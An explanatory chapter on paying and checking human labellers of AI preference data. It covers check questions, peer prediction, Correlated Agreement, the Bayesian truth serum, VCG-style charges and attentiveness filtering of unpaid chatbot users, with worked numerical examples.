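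Labellers who copy a model can do more damage than labellers who click at random. Suppose people who read both outputs split evenly between A and B, and a fifth of labellers copy a language model that always picks A. A then gets 60% of the choices, and a Bradley–Terry fit scores it 0.41 higher than B. With τ = 0.1, a policy that started out producing A and B equally often would end up producing A 58 times as often as B. If the same fifth had clicked at random, the choices would have stayed evenly split.

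Conscientious workers can also drift towards a model's opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 people in which some labellers saw a language model's suggestions while working on subjective tasks. The suggestions made these labellers more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster.

### Check questions

The usual remedy is to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows and pay a bonus for each one a worker gets right. Suppose care costs a worker 10 cents' worth of effort per comparison and raises the chance of passing a check from 50% to 90%. If 5% of comparisons are checks and workers can't tell which, the bonus must be at least

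cost of care / (share checked × rise in pass rate) = $0.10 / (0.05 × 0.4) = $5

With a bonus of that size, a careful worker earns an average of 22.5 cents in bonuses per comparison and a careless one 12.5 cents, because a careless worker passes half the checks by luck. The developer could offset this by cutting the basic rate by 12.5 cents, if the rate is high enough. Checking 20% of comparisons would reduce the minimum bonus to $1.25, but workers would spend more time on questions from which the developer learns nothing new.

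In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that check questions should have nearly certain answers and look like all the other questions. By the formula, if thoughtful people agreed with the official answer only 70% of the time, the bonus would have to be $10, and if they split evenly, no bonus would work. Workers who could recognise the check questions could read only those and click through the rest.

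To check whether workers were careful, Liu, Cai and colleagues used the comparisons about which an existing reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, human labels matched the model's prediction for more than 90% of the most certain tenth. They then tested these questions on 90 Prolific workers against obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Workers who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than workers who failed one, and this gap was larger when the checks were the reward-model comparisons, which look like ordinary questions. These questions are therefore better at identifying careful workers, but the gap doesn't show whether a bonus makes careless workers careful.

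A developer may prefer to pay one bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold. This gives workers a reason to do only enough work to pass it. In the example, someone who reads half the comparisons carefully passes 70% of the checks on average. If the threshold is 70% and there are thousands of checks, a worker who carefully reads slightly more than half is almost certain to earn the bonus. To get full effort, the developer has to set the threshold close to 90%, and then some careful workers will fail through bad luck.

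Adding checks reduces the role of luck only slowly. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that if the developer keeps workers at the desired level of effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result generally shrinks no faster than 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. At that rate, going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the variance about 14-fold. The variance would shrink exponentially if workers didn't adjust their effort to the test.

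### Scoring answers against other people's

Most comparisons have no known correct answer to check labellers against. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed paying people according to how well their answers predict someone else's, a method they called peer prediction.

Suppose labellers compare answers from models A and B, and choose A's 75% of the time. A labeller who prefers A's answer to a given prompt should expect an 80% chance that another labeller will choose A's too. One who prefers B's should expect a 60% chance that the other labeller will choose A's. The developer knows these figures, and treats a choice of A as a forecast of 80% and a choice of B as a forecast of 60%. The larger the forecast's squared error, measured against another labeller's actual choice, the less the developer pays.

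| | Expected squared error if honest | If they report the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller prefers A | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Labeller prefers B | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Labellers who prefer B do better by saying so, even though they expect to be in the minority. A bonus simply for agreeing with other labellers would have paid them to choose A. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, which is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty is sure to be a labeller's best choice only when everyone else is honest too.

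Miller and colleagues make effort worthwhile by scaling up the payments, which can make them very erratic. In the example, a lazy labeller would always choose A and have an expected error of 0.19, while a careful one would average 0.18. For care to earn a labeller an extra 10 cents on average, the developer has to pay $10 per unit of error avoided, so a labeller who honestly chooses A earns $6 less if the other person happens to choose B. The developer can fund the payments directly. In an earlier version of the scheme, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balanced the budget by charging each payment to a participant other than the one whose answer it depended on.

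The method assumes that the developer knows how labellers' answers are related. It also has a bad equilibrium in which everybody chooses A without reading. Each labeller's error is then only 0.04, so labellers earn more this way than by answering honestly.

Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, dealt with both problems by using answers to many questions. For questions with two possible answers, their Correlated Agreement mechanism typically comes down to

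score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

If everybody always chooses A, both terms are 1 and the score is 0. Honest labellers in the example agree on the same question 70% of the time and on different questions 62.5% of the time, so they average 0.075 points, and paying $1.33 per point would cover the 10 cents. The mechanism can estimate the necessary statistics from the answers. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and that honesty pays strictly more than any strategy of answering without looking.

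That guarantee covers average pay, but a worker who dislikes risk or gets a bonus only above some score cares about more than the average. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) designed a mechanism for questions with two possible answers. Under it, being honest gives a worker at least as good a chance as lying of reaching any given score.

Two workers who ask the same chatbot may agree more often than two careful people, and Correlated Agreement would pay them well. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer put the same questions to a language model, group the questions by its answer, and calculate the score within each group. A worker who copies that model gives nearly the same answer throughout a group, so the score's two terms nearly cancel.

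They tested this on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, replacing some labellers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% under ordinary Correlated Agreement. Some real labellers still scored below the average cheater, so docking pay for low scores would penalise people who hadn't cheated.

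The method works best if the developer queries the same model the cheaters use. It also relies on people agreeing with each other in ways that the model's answers don't explain. This held for the five models in the study, but the most capable of them was GPT-4, and current models may predict people's choices better.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to stop pay from favouring the most common answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The answer then earns

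log(actual share / average predicted share)

and people earn a separate reward for accurate predictions. (The average is a geometric mean.) Suppose 30% of labellers choose an output in favour of rent caps, but the average prediction was 20%. Choosing that output scores log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. Choosing the one against caps scores log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, although it is the majority's choice.

Supporters of caps can expect this benefit because their own opinion is some evidence of what others think. A supporter will tend to estimate support to be higher than an opponent does, and so will expect the average prediction to be too low. The argument assumes a large pool of people who start with the same beliefs about the population and update them in the same way. If a well-known poll had already put support at exactly 30%, all the predictions would be right, both answers would score 0, and people would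 earn nothing extra for honesty.

Peer prediction fails in the same situation. If a labeller's preference is no guide to anyone else's, the forecast of other labellers' answers is the same whether the labeller chooses A or B. Both methods pay people for the information their answers give about other people, so neither can reward honest reports of a purely personal taste.

### Charging labellers for their influence

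The discussion so far has assumed that labellers want only money and less work. But a tenant who wants the trained model to favour rent caps might give up a small bonus to influence it. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, an old remedy from economics, charges each participant for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. The limits on strategyproof methods without payment don't apply once the developer can charge labellers.

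Park and colleagues use such charges for labellers who report a probability for each output instead of choosing one. Suppose the combined probability of output A is the average of the reports, and each labeller loses the squared distance between that average and their own opinion. Two labellers report 0.2 and 0.3, and the third believes the probability is 0.7.

| Third labeller reports | Average | Third labeller's own loss | Charge for the others' extra loss | Total |
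|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.165 |

Exaggerating brings the average closer to 0.7, but the charge rises by more than the labeller gains. Park and colleagues prove that a charge can make honesty each labeller's best strategy, whatever the others report, and that the outcome maximises total welfare. The labellers pay this charge. Park and colleagues suggest that public agencies could levy it through taxes, or that AI companies could impose it as a negative payment. In practice, a company would probably have to deduct it from wages.

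*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members, and pays the company that trains the shared model. The company maximises the total reward of all members, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without these payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for instance by understating the value of the outputs it likes least.

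Suppose a group of three values a cautious model at 0.9 per member and a funny one at 0.5, while a group of seven values them at 0.6 and 0.8. Ignoring the penalty, the funny model has the higher total value, 7.1 to 6.9. If the smaller group claims to have four members, the cautious model wins by 7.8 to 7.6. The three real members gain 1.2 in total, but their group must pay 1.4, the amount the other group loses.

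With these payments, every group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and no honest group pays more than the trained model is worth to it. If errors shift each submitted reward by at most ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by misreporting its reward model. The method needs an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it can't handle MaxMin-RLHF.

To calculate the charges, the company has to know which model it would have trained without each group, so 20 groups require 20 extra training runs. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, which takes almost no extra computation but loses the strict guarantee. They tested only two kinds of lie, exaggerating a group's size and exaggerating its preferences, using Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. Both lies benefited the group when there were no charges, but honesty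 was the best strategy once charges were added.

VCG payments suit hospitals better than crowd workers. They rely on participants caring about the trained model and expressing that concern in money, which gives a wealthy landlord more influence than a poor tenant who needs the result just as much. A worker who doesn't care about the model would only want to avoid the charge. In the example with three labellers, the third could do this by reporting 0.25, the average of the other two. An indifferent worker would therefore have an incentive to guess what other people will report, and no reason to read the outputs.

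In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model a labeller who chooses both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They want a payment scheme under which, roughly, answering without looking isn't an equilibrium, honesty is a best response when other labellers are honest, and labellers do better by making an effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove has these properties but haven't yet.

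### When pay teaches people to conform

The simplest agreement bonus gives dissenters a reason to lie. Suppose 70% of labellers always prefer the output against rent caps and 30% always prefer the one in favour. If the developer pays 50 cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague, a supporter of caps earns an average of 15 cents by answering honestly and 35 cents by copying the majority. If half the supporters copy the majority, the share of choices against caps rises from 70% to 85% and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.73, so disagreement that the developer could have measured becomes bias in the data. Hao and Duan's accuracy weights also penalised minority views, but they did not affect the pay of labellers who kept expressing them.

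Subtracting agreement on different questions doesn't solve this when people want different things. The table assumes that outputs appear on the left or right at random, the developer records which side each labeller chose, and everyone else answers honestly.

| What the developer pays for | Score of a supporter who answers honestly | Score of a supporter who copies the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with any other labeller | 0.3 | 0.7 |
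| Correlated Agreement with any other labeller | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Correlated Agreement with other supporters only | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agreement with their own earlier answers | 1 | 1 |

As the third row shows, comparing labellers with similar people can restore the incentive to be honest. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) cites a method that combines Correlated Agreement with clustering in mixed populations, though that method's purpose is to reduce the number of answers needed to learn the statistics. A developer could also use clusters to protect dissenters, but the protection would depend on how the developer formed them. If the clusters are based on recorded characteristics, such as whether someone rents, a tenant who opposes caps will feel the same pressure to conform inside the tenants' cluster. Clustering by the answers themselves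 may put workers who all copy one chatbot in a cluster of their own, where they agree almost perfectly.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking labellers against experts works poorly when preferences differ, and proposes checking them against their own earlier answers. Labellers who disagree with the experts then lose nothing by answering honestly. Suppose careful labellers pick their preferred output nine times out of ten, so they give the same answer to a repeated comparison 82% of the time, while labellers who click at random do so 50% of the time. If 5% of comparisons are repeats and care costs a labeller 10 cents per comparison, the bonus for each matching answer must be at least $6.25 to make care worthwhile.

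This bonus would pay the most to workers who follow a simple rule, such as always picking the longer output, because they give the same answer whenever a question is repeated.

A developer could also avoid tying pay to opinions by checking attention only on comparisons that no thoughtful person would dispute and paying a flat rate for the rest. This is probably the safest of these options for honest dissenters, but it works only while workers can't guess which comparisons are checks. A worker who realises that questions about rent caps never affect the bonus can stop reading them, even though the developer most needs considered answers to those questions.

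### Users who aren't paid

A chatbot user who picks one of two answers has no contract, so there is no pay to adjust. The company can't easily insert check questions either, because users write their own prompts, and it can't expect them to judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, and watching how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. They describe this as

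P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. It does much the same job as the reliability numbers for paid labellers. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and a random clicker 50%.

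One user's choices aren't enough to distinguish attention from taste. Someone who picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everybody and that the company can estimate it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by its engineers or language experts. They then estimate how attentiveness varies across users and combine that with each user's record to infer that user's attentiveness.

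The main experiments used simulated users, typically 400 with 50 comparisons each, and a model trained with DPO on comparisons from the most attentive 80%. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model in all four tests, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. When both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, filtering didn't help. A very large difference between the models makes attention easier to detect but can make the comparisons less useful for training.

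Real users may provide far fewer than 50 comparisons. With only ten, a labeller who clicks at random has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model's answer at least seven times and so appearing to pay close attention.

Sincere disagreement causes a more serious problem. A user who reads everything but prefers the weaker model's short answers will look careless, and the filter may remove their choices. If the stronger model is also more flattering, users who like flattery will look especially attentive. The simulation couldn't reveal either error because one reward model supplied every attentive user's preferences. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies. They also raise the possibility of rewarding attentive feedback with credit points or badges. This would give users who prefer the weaker model's answers a reason to stop choosing them.
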